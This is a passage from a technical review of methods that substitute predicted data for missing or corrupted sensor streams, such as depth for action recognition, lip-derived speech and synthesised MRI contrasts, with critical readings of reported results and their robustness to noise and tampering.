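| Indoor detection, 2016 method | 26.6 | 29.0 | 30.5 | – |
| Indoor objects, 2018 method | 52.9 | 54.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| Indoor objects, follow-up method | 52.9 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| Aerial, Vaihingen | 83.5 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Aerial, Potsdam | 85.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 87.6 |

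Predicted depth beat the pair of colour networks every time, but the share of the gain that came from adding a second network varied widely. It was about a fifth on Vaihingen, 60% for the 2016 detector and almost nine tenths on Potsdam. On Potsdam, predicted depth beat the pair by 0.1 points on three test images, which means little by itself. The margin grew to about 0.6 points when Kampffmeyer and colleagues stopped giving extra weight to rare classes in training. They suspect that a colour network can already tell roofs from roads in the Potsdam photographs, which are sharper. That would fit the general expectation that a reconstructor adds less as the baseline improves.

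Neither paper by Garcia and colleagues tests a pair of colour networks on the NTU videos, so it is unclear how much of the 6.9-point cross-subject gain reported in 2018 came from training with depth and how much came from adding a second network.

Whatever survives the control probably comes from the training signal. A label tells a network only which of 60 actions it is seeing, while the depth network's features provide a detailed target for every video. The starting weights seem to carry part of this signal. In Hoffman and colleagues' validation test, a hallucination network that started from the depth network's weights brought the system to 24.2, one that started from the colour network's weights brought it to 22.4, and one that started from random weights brought it to 20.3, slightly below colour alone. (The random start also discarded what the network had learned from a large set of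 everyday photographs, so it was at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to depth.)

Predicted features can resemble real depth features and still have nothing to do with the action in the video. In the follow-up, when the discriminator only had to separate real features from predicted ones, the hallucination network learned to fool it almost perfectly but recognised actions with 1.81% accuracy, about chance for 60 classes. Accuracy rose to 59.87% when the discriminator also had to classify the action, and to 63.03% when it also received the position of each frame in the clip.

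The oddest result in the follow-up is that, on a small dataset of 1,475 action videos, colour with predicted depth scored 91.64% and colour with real depth only 89.93%. Predicted depth is computed from the colour video, so it can't add information that colour with real depth lacks. But the depth network was a poor classifier on this dataset (71.09% by itself) and the hallucination network was a better one (83.94%), so averaging with the hallucination network helped more.

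Predicting a complete depth image did much worse. Hoffman and colleagues fed the output of a strong depth estimator into their unchanged detector and got about 22, against 27 for colour alone. They blame at least part of the drop on the mismatch between estimated and real depth, the danger Le Morvan and colleagues identified in chaining a reconstructor to a fixed predictor. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a group that retrained its model on estimated depth and still saw no gain in labelling image regions. On the indoor objects in the table, two ways of predicting depth images reached 50.5% and 50.2%, both below the single colour network. One produced excellent depth maps for the training images but poor ones for new images, and the other missed the fine detail that distinguishes one object from another.

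### When real depth is worse than predicted depth

A system with a depth camera needs to know how bad the camera's data must be before a prediction is preferable. Garcia and colleagues tested this on the cross-view split by multiplying the depth image by random noise,

$$I' = I \cdot n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2),$$

and raising the variance $\sigma^2$ step by step. The system with predicted depth never reads the depth image, so its accuracy is a flat line, at 77.21% in the 2018 paper and 81.50% in the follow-up, and the experiment measures when the fusion model falls below it.

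According to the follow-up, the fusion model is already below the line at a noise variance of 0.1. Without noise it scored 85.49%, four points above the line, so it crosses somewhere between zero and 0.1. Garcia and colleagues call 0.1 a low level of noise, which seems generous to their method. A variance of 0.1 means a standard deviation of 0.32, and if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, about a third of the pixels change by more than 32%.

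The comparison overstates the benefit of predicted depth in another way too. By the follow-up's figures, a system that stopped using the depth camera and relied on its colour network would score 80.01% at every noise level. Most of the recovered accuracy therefore comes from ignoring the damaged stream, and the prediction adds the last 1.5 points. The fusion model had also trained on clean depth, and on the indoor objects, a version trained with randomly blanked inputs resisted the noise slightly better.

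The noise in this experiment is random and affects only the depth stream, while the colour video is always clean. Garcia and colleagues note that the depth camera behind the NTU videos has at least six sources of noise, and they simulate one. Small changes to the depth image, chosen to cause errors, might defeat the fusion model at a variance far below 0.1, which would strengthen the case for switching to the predicted features. These papers have no evidence on that, or on changes to the colour video, which would affect both networks.

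In the follow-up, Garcia and colleagues propose using the discriminator's output to decide when to drop the depth camera. At the end of training, the discriminator can't distinguish real depth features from predicted ones and puts the probability of "predicted" at about one half. That probability rises as noise in the depth image grows, and on the indoor objects it turned sharply upward at about the noise level where the fusion model's accuracy dropped. They propose using that turning point as the signal to switch.

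The proposal is attractive for a system with two sensors because the discriminator judges the depth features without consulting the colour video. With only two sensors, you can't tell from a disagreement which one is wrong. But Garcia and colleagues plot average confidence against noise level and don't report the rate of false alarms or missed detections for single images. An attacker who knew about the discriminator could also look for a depth image that misleads the fusion model but still produces normal-looking features.

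The aerial experiments tested how much performance such a system loses by accepting either predicted or real depth. On Potsdam, Kampffmeyer and colleagues' model scored 86.53% with predicted depth and 87.20% with the real height map, without retraining. A model trained only for the case with both streams scored 87.58%, so the flexibility lowered the score by about 0.4 points.

### Learning from a noisy teacher

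All of these methods rely on a teacher network trained on good data, though the teacher doesn't have to be strong. On the indoor objects, the depth network scored only 40.2%, far below colour alone, but its predicted features still helped. If a sensor in the training set is mostly noise, however, the student may learn the noise too.

Recent distillation work has moved away from a single depth teacher. The proxy tokens of 2025 keep the feature-matching penalty but apply it to large pretrained transformers. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Purify-then-Align*, build the teacher from all the sensors at once and try to limit the damage from the bad ones. The teacher's feature is a weighted sum,

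$$f_T = \sum_i w_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the feature from sensor $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to one. The network's own parameters learn from the training set, while the weights learn from a separate validation set, so a sensor keeps a high weight only if it helps on examples outside the training set.

Each student network takes input from one sensor. Weng and colleagues treat its feature as a noisy version of the teacher's, and train a small diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise step by step) on the teacher's features. A second small network estimates how much noise to mix into the student's feature, and the diffusion model then cleans it in five steps. The output approximates the fused feature of all the sensors, whereas a hallucination network approximates the feature of one missing sensor.

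They tested the method on estimating a person's pose from depth, LiDAR or Wi-Fi signals, which reflect off the body. The table gives the average error in joint position, in millimetres, when only one sensor is available. X-Fi is the strongest earlier model they compared with.

| Sensor available | X-Fi | Full method | Without the distillation | Without the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 96.4 | 84.8 | 89.7 | 158.0 |
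| LiDAR | 130.1 | 68.3 | 76.3 | 183.0 |
| Wi-Fi | 210.1 | 182.2 | 187.9 | 237.0 |

The weights matter far more here than the distillation, which accounts for 5 to 8 millimetres. Without the weights, the method does worse than X-Fi on every sensor. On a second dataset, of actions recorded with radar, Wi-Fi and radio tags, removing them lowered accuracy by less than three points for any single sensor. Weng and colleagues suggest that such similar types of signal are easier to align. The headline gain on that dataset, 26.6 points for Wi-Fi, is measured against X-Fi's 55.7%, but an older baseline had already reached 77.8%.

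The weights didn't fully remove the effect of the bad sensor either. LiDAR with Wi-Fi gave an error of 74.7 millimetres, worse than LiDAR alone. When Weng and colleagues aligned each predicted skeleton with the true one before measuring, so that only the shape of the pose counted, their method was slightly worse than X-Fi for depth and clearly worse for Wi-Fi (114.6 against 103.9). They suspect that the model falls back on a plausible average pose when the signal lacks detail. This would be a problem for a system that replaces a sensor, because an average pose looks reasonable whatever the person is doing.

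All of these tests remove whole sensors. The model also learns a single weight for each sensor before deployment. That suits a sensor that is always poor, like the Wi-Fi here, but a LiDAR with a high weight from training would keep it even while an attacker fed it false points.

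## Speech recovered from lip movements

Colour video alone is enough to recognise most of the actions in the depth experiments, but lip movements are a much weaker substitute for sound. Here the sound is the untrusted stream and the video is the clean one. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation*, built a speech recogniser with a *word error rate* on TED talks of 1.5% from clean sound and 27.9% from video of the speaker's mouth alone. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, and can exceed 100% when the output contains many extra words.

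### Sounds that look the same

A *phoneme* is a unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, and a *viseme* is the shape the mouth makes while producing it. Several phonemes can share a viseme. The lips close in the same way for p, b and m, so "pat", "bat" and "mat" look almost identical on video.

Suppose someone says "there's a bat by the front door" and the sound cuts out during "bat". For each candidate word $w$,

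$$P(w \mid \text{video, context}) \;\propto\; P(\text{video} \mid w)\; P(w \mid \text{context}).$$

The first factor is about the same for all three words, so the choice depends on the context. If a language model gives "mat" a 90% chance in this sentence and "bat" 9%, the best rule is to fill in "mat" every time. This rule is usually right, and its errors are concentrated in sentences where the speaker said something unexpected, such as that somebody left a bat by the door. A better lip reader wouldn't help much, because the video has little information about which of the three words was spoken.

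### Clean sound predicted from a damaged face

CAV2vec, the training method that Kim and colleagues propose, prepares a speech recogniser for audio and video that are damaged at the same time. It starts from AV-HuBERT, a model already trained on about 1,760 hours of people talking. Kim and colleagues add noise with ten times the power of the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB) to 30–50% of most soundtracks. They also blur each video or paste an object over the mouth for 10–50% of the video's length.

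A *student* network sees the damaged clip and a *teacher* network sees the clean one. The teacher has the same structure, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. With $A$ and $V$ for the clean sound and video, $\tilde A$ and $\tilde V$ for the damaged ones, $f_\theta$ for the student and $f$ for the teacher, the two main losses are

$$\sum_{t \in C^v} \big\| f_\theta(0, \tilde V)_t - f(A, 0)_t \big\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t \in C^a} \big\| f_\theta(\tilde A, 0)_t - f(0, V)_t \big\|^2 ,$$

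where 0 marks an absent stream and $C^v$ and $C^a$ are the damaged moments in the video and the sound. In the first loss, the student sees only a damaged face and has to predict the features that the teacher computes from clean sound. The second loss reverses the roles. Two further losses train the student to fill in masked stretches of the clip, and a decoder then learns to write out the words.

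After training, Kim and colleagues remove the small layers that made the predictions. At test time, the recogniser receives both streams, damaged or not, and nothing replaces either. CAV2vec is therefore closer to cross-modal distillation than to the decide, predict and feed procedure, and it has no switch.

The table gives word error rates on TED talks, averaged over five noise levels from −10 to +10 dB. The video also had an object over the mouth and some blur or visual noise for part of each clip. AV-RelScore is an earlier method that estimates how reliable each stream is from moment to moment. Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on top of AV-HuBERT because the original did poorly.

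| Noise in the sound | Sound alone (CAV2vec) | Both, AV-HuBERT | Both, AV-RelScore | Both, CAV2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babble of voices | 35.2 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| Another speaker | 20.3 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Music and natural sounds | 13.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| None | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

With the same damage to the video, lip reading alone gave an error of 33.9%. Under babble, the two damaged streams together did far better than either alone. But the test is fairly easy, because the video damage lasts for only part of each clip and is unrelated to the audio damage. Under the loudest babble, the error rose to 25.8% for CAV2vec and 30.6% for AV-HuBERT.

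CAV2vec also handled kinds of damage that were not in its training data. Averaged over all the noises, its error was 5.2% with hands over the mouth and 5.1% with a pixelated face, compared with 6.2% and 5.8% for AV-HuBERT.

It is less clear how much of this comes from predicting one modality from the other. AV-HuBERT's average error fell only from 6.0% to 5.8% after the same extra training on damaged clips. A version of CAV2vec that predicted clean sound from damaged sound, and clean video from damaged video, reached 5.2%. The cross-modal version reached 5.1% and led by 0.1 to 0.4 points across all six test mixtures. Its lip-reading error on clean video was only slightly lower than AV-HuBERT's (27.9% against 28.7%), although half of the new task was to infer sound from a face. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to combine damaged streams, and little from recovering more speech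 from the lips.

### Combining the streams as text

*Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Kim, 2025), a dissertation by CAV2vec's first author, reports tests of recognisers on damaged BBC recordings. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, got 25.8% of the words wrong from the sound, and a lip reader got 39.7% wrong. A recogniser that used both streams still got 24.9% wrong. Someone who knew the right answer and picked the correct words from the two single-stream models' lists of guesses would get only 4.5% wrong. No real system knows the answer, so this is only a bound, but it suggests that the correct words are often available and that the usual way of fusing the streams loses them.

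Kim's own system gives both lists to a language model, which writes the transcript. He reports that it makes up to 57.7% fewer errors than the sound-only recogniser, while language models that correct only the list from the sound make about 10% fewer.

*Read My Lips* (Razlighi, Ning et al., 2026) uses a similar approach to produce the missing speech itself. A lip-reading model takes the video and returns its ten most likely transcripts of the whole sentence. Whisper transcribes whatever is still audible, and a simple detector marks any silent gap and its length. A 12-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned for this task, picks the best lip-reading transcript and edits it to fit the audible words. A 22-billion-parameter generator then takes the video, the damaged audio and the edited text, and produces a new soundtrack in time with the lips.

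The system has to decide how far to trust the damaged sound. It runs the generator up to six times, with three choices of text (none, the lip reader's best guess, or the language model's version) and with the damaged sound either present or muted. It then scores each resulting transcript $y$ by

$$e(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid \text{sound})}{p(y \mid \text{silence})} + \log\frac{p(y \mid \text{lips})}{p(y \mid \text{frozen mouth})}.$$

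Each term measures how much a stream supports the transcript beyond what a recogniser would predict without that stream. This is meant to stop a sentence from being chosen merely because it sounds natural. The system then picks the transcript that differs least from the others, with higher-scoring transcripts counting for more. The method is a form of switch, since it can mute the sound. When babble at 100 times the power of the speech covered the whole clip, the sound's best score fell from about 80 to about 3, and the system muted the sound in 88% of clips. It kept the sound in every clean clip.

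For lookalike words the score does little, since the video supports "bat" and "mat" about equally.

### Error rates by kind of damage

Razlighi and colleagues tested their system on 4.8-second clips from two collections, using two lip readers. The table shows word error rates with the better lip reader, USR 2.0, when noise covers the whole clip.

| Noise in the sound | Whisper, sound alone | USR 2.0, lips alone | USR 2.0, lips and sound | Full system |
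|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babble, 10 times the speech power | 91.8 | 47.4 | 62.4 | 40.1 |
| Babble, 3 times | 52.9 | 47.4 | 28.8 | 26.6 |
| Familiar sound effects, 3 times | 47.7 | 47.4 | 35.4 | 20.6 |
| New sound effects, 3 times | 48.0 | 47.4 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| Another speaker, 3 times | 104.8 | 47.4 | 104.3 | 21.1 |

In two rows, the recogniser that uses both streams did much worse than lips alone. With a second speaker it was as bad as Whisper, presumably because it transcribed the wrong person. Sui and colleagues measured the same failure for text and images, but with a missing stream instead of a damaged one. The full system avoids this failure in every row. Its large lead over lips alone comes from using the surviving sound, which a reconstruction from video alone would discard. A specialised model for separating voices matched the full system when there was a second speaker, with 20.7%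 on the clips it could process.

Razlighi and colleagues also varied how much of the clip was damaged, this time with the weaker lip reader, Auto-AVSR.

| Damage | One word | Four words | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, full system | 12.2 | 21.3 | 48.9 |
| Babble at 100 times the speech power, full system | 12.3 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| The same babble, one fixed setting that keeps the sound | 13.7 | 27.3 | 75.4 |
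| Lip reader alone | 48.8 | 49.9 | 48.8 |

The error on undamaged clips was 10.1%. When the whole clip was silent, the error was 48.8% with the lip reader alone and 48.9% with a language model and a very large generator added. The extra models helped only where some sound was left.

These averages also combine very different recordings. The lip reader got 29.3% of words wrong on the first collection, which resembles the training data, and 63.8% wrong on the second, which consists of conversations from another source. Whisper is part of the system and is also used to score its output, which could make the results look better than they are. However, scoring with a different recogniser gave an average error under noise of 28.8%, compared with 27.2% with Whisper, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

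For missing words, Razlighi and colleagues mostly report how often the system recovered the whole silent passage exactly, which is a stricter measure. They cut one to ten consecutive words, or one, three or five in a smaller set of 44 clips with hard-to-read lips (side views, covered mouths, animated characters).

| What the system uses | Ordinary clips | Hard-to-read lips |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the audible words only | 3.2% | 23.3% |
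| Lip reader alone | 30.7% | 8.6% |
| Language model with audible words and lip reader's guesses | 36.2% | 22.4% |
| Full system | 39.3% | 25.9% |

Without the lips, the language model could do almost nothing on ordinary clips, but it did as well on the hard clips as it did with them. Razlighi and colleagues conclude that the surrounding words are more informative in the hard clips. The gaps in those clips are also shorter, and the dialogue may be unusually predictable because most of the clips come from generated videos and the rest from films and animation. When the sound was noisy instead of having gaps, the system got 29.6% of the words wrong on the hard clips, compared with 54.1% for Whisper on the noisy sound and 72.5% for Auto-AVSR with lips and sound.

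### Fluent mistakes

An example from Razlighi and colleagues shows why the language model is useful and why its mistakes are hard to notice. A woman explains how to "roll a candle out of wax paper" for a candle holder, with the words "candle out" silenced. None of the lip reader's ten guesses contained those words. The closest was "control a cattle out of wax paper". The language model used the later mention of a candle holder to get the words right. Without it, the generator produced "keletor of wax paper" from the video alone and "gullet of wax paper" from the lip reader's best guess.

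The versions without a language model made obvious mistakes. A language model is more likely to make a mistake such as "mat" for "bat" in a sentence that still makes sense, and the generator then speaks the wrong word as written. When Razlighi and colleagues gave the generator the true words, it reproduced 96.6% of the silent passages correctly, so most errors must already be in the text.

Neither team measures how often this happens. Word error rate and exact recovery count a sensible wrong word the same as a nonsense word, and Razlighi and colleagues don't report how many of their errors were fluent. On the hard clips, which give a rough idea of the scale, the language model working from context alone failed to recover the passage exactly in 77% of cases, though some of those failures will have been a single small word.

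Measures of sound quality don't help detect wrong words, since a restored clip can score higher on naturalness than the original recording. In the listening study, 16 people preferred the system's output to that of five competitors, but they had the clean recording for comparison. Users of the system wouldn't have that recording, and it is unknown whether they would catch a wrong word.

When the system mutes the sound, the generator also creates a voice based on the speaker's appearance. On a similarity scale where two clips of the same person score 0.61 and clips of two different people score 0.05, these voices scored 0.19. The generator also resynthesises the undamaged parts of the clip instead of copying them. Razlighi and colleagues advise marking the output as restored and never treating it as evidence of what a person said. This advice seems right, and it would apply even if the error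 rates were much lower, because the errors fall on unexpected words.

### Random noise and deliberate changes

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Razlighi and colleagues tested their systems against a deliberate attacker. All the damage was random and came from recorded noise, other voices, silence, or objects over the mouth. The results are good evidence of how the systems would handle cafés, bad microphones and dropped calls, but they don't cover adversarial perturbations, which could be far quieter than the babble in these tests.

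Muting the sound gives limited protection because it removes only the soundtrack given to the generator. In noisy clips, the language model still receives Whisper's transcript of the sound and guesses from a recogniser that uses both sound and lips, so an attacker could still change the words through the text. Of the 268 clips that the loudest babble covered completely, 213 used the muted generator with the language model's text. Only 23 used it with the lip reader's guess, which depends on the lips alone. The system also mutes the sound only when it supports no transcript well, whereas an attacker would prefer sound that supports the wrong transcript. The closest test to this added a second speaker. The system kept the sound in about 95% of those clips and still did well, but the real speaker's voice was also present, at a third of the power. Nobody tested replacing the voice completely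 with a clear recording of another sentence. On clean clips, the sound contributed 79 to the chosen transcript's score and the lips 57, so the system might well follow the sound if the two conflicted, depending on how strongly each stream counts against the other's sentence.

A mismatch between lip movements and sound could reveal that the audio is corrupted. Razlighi and colleagues built a detector that looks for a moving mouth without speech, and it found 82 to 90% of gaps that they had filled with background noise or very faint speech. It also wrongly flagged 2.7% of undamaged clips in one collection and 9.2% in the other. Such a detector would miss an attacker's change from "bat" to "mat" in the soundtrack, because the lip movements fit both words.

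In *Read My Lips*, the video affects the output through both the lip reader and the generator. In clips with severe noise, Razlighi and colleagues gave the generator the lip reader's text from the correct video, but showed it video of the same person saying something else. The error rate rose from 40.9% to 72.5%, and by another nine points when the lip reader also saw the wrong video. They took the replacement clips from nearby in the same recording and did not search for damaging ones, so deliberately chosen video could do more harm.

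## Medical scans synthesised from another type of scan

Hospitals have a practical reason to replace one scan with a prediction, but the mistakes can be hard to notice. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can record the same tissue with different scanner settings, each producing a different *contrast* that counts as a modality. Doctors examining a brain tumour usually want four images. T1 images show the anatomy, and T2 and FLAIR images show swelling and the spread of the tumour. A second T1 image, taken after an injection of a gadolinium-based agent, shows where the tumour has damaged the blood-brain barrier.

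Hospitals often lack one of the four contrasts. *D3Seg* (Ali, Mian and colleagues, 2026) gives two common reasons: protocols differ between hospitals, and the injection does not suit every patient. Programs that outline tumours mostly expect all four contrasts and get worse without them, which is a reason to predict the missing one. The hospital knows which scan it lacks, so no switch is needed. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from tests in which a stream is absent and the remaining scans have not been tampered with.

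### Matching the patient or matching the type

Let $a$ be a scan of the available contrast, $b$ the real scan of the missing contrast from the same patient, and $f$ the reconstructor. A *paired loss* penalises the difference between the prediction and that patient's real scan, most simply

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(a) - b\|_1,$$

the average absolute error. Training requires patients who had both scans. When $a$ doesn't determine what $b$ looks like, this loss favours caution. Suppose that a patch of tissue brightens after the injection in 30% of patients whose other scans look alike. The prediction with the smallest absolute error is a patch that never brightens, and the one with the smallest squared error brightens by 30% in everyone. The typical mistake is therefore a missing or faint tumour.

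A *distribution-matching loss* only requires the output to look like a typical scan of the missing type. A discriminator $D$ learns to tell real scans from synthetic ones by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_b \log D(b) + \mathbb{E}_a \log\big(1 - D(f(a))\big),$$

while $f$ learns to fool it. Here $a$ and $b$ can come from different patients, which makes training data easier to find. But nothing in the formula ties the output to the patient. CycleGAN, a popular method of this kind, adds a network $g$ that translates back and penalises $|g(f(a)) - a|$. This discourages $f$ from ignoring its input, but $f$ can still change the anatomy and hide the details that $g$ needs elsewhere in the image. A conditional GAN instead shows the discriminator the input alongside the output, which again requires pairs.

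Some arithmetic shows how far unpaired matching can go wrong. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the input scans and a fraction $q$ of the target scans contain a tumour. If $f$ matches the target distribution perfectly, a fraction $q$ of its outputs contain a tumour, so

$$\text{(tumours added)} - \text{(tumours removed)} = q - p,$$

with both counted as shares of all scans. At least $|q-p|$ of all patients get a scan with the wrong diagnosis. With $p = 50\%$ and $q = 0$, every tumour disappears. With $q = 90\%$, at least four fifths of the healthy patients gain one. Even $q = p$ only guarantees that the totals agree, since the model could add as many tumours as it removes.

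### Thirty-three models

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this by translating FLAIR images into T1 images. They used simulated brain scans with both contrasts, so they could compare each translation with the true T1 image. Of 1,700 image slices, half with tumours, they used 1,400 to build training sets and held out 300, of which 53% had tumours.

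Cohen and colleagues compared CycleGAN, a conditional GAN and a plain paired loss (the absolute error above). For each, they trained 11 models, raising the share of tumour slices in the target images from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. CycleGAN's input images stayed half healthy throughout, but for the two paired methods the share had to change in the inputs too. A small classifier, rather than a doctor, judged whether each translated slice had a tumour. They also measured the average pixel error against the real T1 image.

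As the share of tumour slices in CycleGAN's target training data rose, the classifier labelled a larger share of held-out slices as tumours. The model removed tumours from patients' scans when the target data had none, and added them to healthy brains when the target data had only tumours. For the conditional GAN, the classifier's labels varied less, but the pixel error changed with the tumour share, and tumours in the sample images gradually grew as that share rose.

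The plain paired loss was affected least, but a model trained with it clearly failed to translate tumours if it had seen none in training. A model trained only on tumour slices could still translate healthy ones. Cohen and colleagues think this is because every tumour slice also contains healthy tissue.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because the classifier was right on only 80% of test slices, the scans were simulated, and tumour shares of 0% and 100% are extreme. CycleGAN also trained on inputs and targets with different tumour shares, while the paired methods never did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the mismatch. In practice the two often occur together, since unpaired scans may come from different groups of patients. Cohen and colleagues advised against showing translated images to doctors for diagnosis, but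 did not object to using them as extra training data.

### Influence through the training data

The experiment implies a security risk that Cohen and colleagues didn't test, because anyone who influences the reconstructor's training data influences what it invents. With unpaired training, an attacker might not need to forge any scans, since changing the mix of patients in the target set would shift the output. A reviewer who checked the scans one by one would find them all genuine, and would have to check the proportions to find the problem. Paired training looks harder to influence this way, since the plain paired loss failed clearly only when tumours were completely absent.

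This is an inference from a study of bias in which the researchers set the proportions themselves. No published study seems to have poisoned a medical scan translator. The nearest test is probably *I2I Backdoor* (2024), which planted hidden triggers in general image-to-image networks. An attacker could also leave the training data alone and change the input. Buğday et al. (2026) demonstrated such an attack in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, using an algorithm that provokes invented content in networks that reconstruct MRI images from accelerated scans. Those networks clean up a single scan and do not translate between contrasts.

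### Missing contrasts in tumour segmentation

Most recent work feeds the prediction to a program that outlines the tumour, a task called segmentation. The usual score is the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|},$$

where $X$ is the predicted region and $Y$ the expert's. It runs from 0 to 100 when given in per cent. Researchers score the whole tumour, its core, and the enhancing part that brightens after the injection.

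Ali and colleagues predict missing features instead of images, and only for the two most important contrasts, FLAIR and contrast-enhanced T1. A small diffusion model generates the features, using the available scans as a guide. To check the predictions, the method hides a random part of the guide and compares how much each feature changes with how much it changes when the whole guide is removed. It then recomputes the features that are too sensitive.

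The gain from this prediction is small. Ali and colleagues trained and tested on 1,251 scans of gliomas, a common type of brain tumour. With only FLAIR and plain T1 available, predicting the contrast-enhanced features raised the enhancing-tumour score from 64.4 to 65.5. The full system scored about 87 with all four real contrasts, so the prediction closed roughly a twentieth of the gap. On 279 scans of meningiomas, a tumour type absent from the training data, the full system scored 91 to 92 on the enhancing tumour with every combination that included the real contrast-enhanced scan, and 46 to 59 with every other combination. Much of what the injection reveals doesn't seem to be present in the other contrasts. But the whole tumour shows up well on FLAIR, and the full system scored nearly as high on it with two contrasts (92.6) as with four (93.0).

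*No Modality Left Behind* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared image synthesis directly with feature prediction and distillation on 1,350 patients and all 15 combinations of contrasts. The table gives the range of average Dice scores for the three existing methods in each group. Methods in the last group are trained on randomly incomplete inputs and use neither prediction nor a teacher model.

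| Approach | Whole tumour | Core | Enhancing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesise the missing image | 69.3–72.7 | 41.7–51.1 | 33.8–48.1 |
| Predict its features | 65.4–80.2 | 37.9–52.2 | 35.8–48.8 |
| Distil from a teacher with all four contrasts | 75.3–81.9 | 47.9–54.0 | 46.9–52.9 |
| Train on incomplete inputs | 70.2–78.6 | 39.4–47.9 | 38.4–47.1 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that distillation works best, and their own distillation method scored 83.9 on the whole tumour and 64.5 on the core. But the groups' scores overlap, with one feature-prediction method beating two of the three distillation methods on the core. Without its main distillation module, Zhu and colleagues' method still scored 61.5 on the core, 7.5 points above the best competitor, so much of its lead seems to come from other parts of the design. Some of the competitors' scores also look wrong. One older distillation method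 scored 24.7 on the core with contrast-enhanced T1 alone and 58.7 with plain T1 alone, whereas most methods score higher with the contrast-enhanced scan. Swapped columns would explain this and would leave the averages unchanged.

Image synthesis has kept improving. Liu, Aung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Completeness Perception with Diffusion Transformer for Unified 3D MRI Synthesis*, report better synthetic images than earlier methods on three large MRI datasets. Their model generates missing contrasts in 3D and has learned to detect how many are missing and which ones. This is a small step towards a switch, though the model detects absent scans and not altered ones. Better images don't guarantee better segmentation. The fair test is to compare segmentation from three real contrasts and a synthesised fourth with segmentation from the three real ones alone. *Towards Personalized Multi-Modal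 MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) found that adding the synthesised contrast improved segmentation of all three tumour regions.

As with predicted depth, a stronger model of the real scans might remove some of that gain. Many papers don't compare their results with those from the real scans alone. For example, *Segmentation-Assisted Brain MRI Synthesis with Cross-Image Multi-Contrast Feature Memory Bank Retrieval Augmentation* (2026) feeds synthesised images to a fixed segmentation model in all 14 missing-contrast scenarios, but compares its method with other synthesis methods rather than with the real scans alone.

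### Contrast without the injection

In breast MRI, researchers want to predict the image taken after a gadolinium injection from the image taken before it, which would spare patients the injection. *Toward Contrast-Free Breast MRI* (2026) measured cancer detection by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it. The AUROC was 0.866 for the synthetic images and 0.865 for the original images. Combining the predictions from both raised it to 0.901.

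The paper presents this as evidence that the synthetic images carry useful information that the originals don't fully capture. That can't be literally true if the generator's only input is the originals, and some of the gain may come from combining two sets of predictions, as with the pairs of colour networks. Overall performance was lower on a dataset closer to ordinary clinical practice, where many examinations show nothing suspicious.

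The choice between paired and distribution-matching losses remains unresolved in scan synthesis. In *Lesion-Gated Hybrid Synthesis for Virtual Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI* (Yoshimoto, 2026), a network trained on paired losses cut the squared pixel error by about 55% compared with the unprocessed input, but its output was perceptually less similar to the real scan than the input was. A generator trained with a discriminator had the best perceptual score of any single model, but it had 29% more pixel error and a 24% worse score for structure inside the tumour. That generator was also trained with paired losses, so combining the two kinds of loss did not remove the conflict between perceptual similarity and accuracy.

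Yoshimoto's solution was to treat the tumour separately from the rest of the image. Five networks estimate where the tumour is from the image taken before the injection. Inside that area, the networks trained on paired losses predict how much the tissue brightens, and outside it the generator contributes some of the texture. A final step reduces the predicted brightening of the background by 10%, because the combined output tended to exaggerate it. The estimate of the tumour's position is only moderately good (a Dice score of 70), and a tumour that it misses gets no extra brightening. The method came sixth in an international challenge.

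### Measuring what the model made up

One of that challenge's scores tests whether the brightening appears in the right place. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), a fixed classifier has to distinguish the tumour's region in the synthetic image from the mirrored region in the other breast. When Yoshimoto sharpened his images, perceptual similarity improved by 19.9% but this score fell by 9.5%, in a test on only five cases.

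The score is weak evidence of how a model performs on healthy patients. All 1,506 patients in the challenge's public training set have biopsy-confirmed cancer, and the set uses the slice where each patient's tumour is largest. The tumour share is therefore 100%, as it was when CycleGAN drew tumours into healthy brains in Cohen and colleagues' study. Training on paired scans should reduce that risk, but these scores would not detect a tumour that a model added to a healthy woman's scan.

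*Improving Virtual Contrast Enhancement using Longitudinal Data* (2025) cites studies in which people examined images with synthetic contrast and found missed lesions, invented findings and excessive smoothing. It gives these problems as the reason hospitals don't use synthetic contrast routinely.

Newer measures are meant to automate the search for invented content, so far mainly in networks that restore a poor scan of one contrast. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) flags suspicious patches using an adjustable threshold, and its developers reviewed the flagged patches from four MRI images with a medical officer. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025) compares the volumes of brain tissues, because standard quality scores may miss invented content. *HalluGen* (2025) provides test material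 consisting of 2,900 brain images with deliberately invented patches in known places.

Comparisons with a real scan can test a reconstructor in advance, but they can't check its output for a patient whose real scan doesn't exist. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) shows why the input can't fill that gap. The paper's experiments pasted details such as blood vessels into brain images, chosen so that the scanner's measurements barely changed. If two patients' true images $x$ and $x'$ produce the same input, the reconstructor gives both the same output $\hat{x}$, and by the triangle inequality

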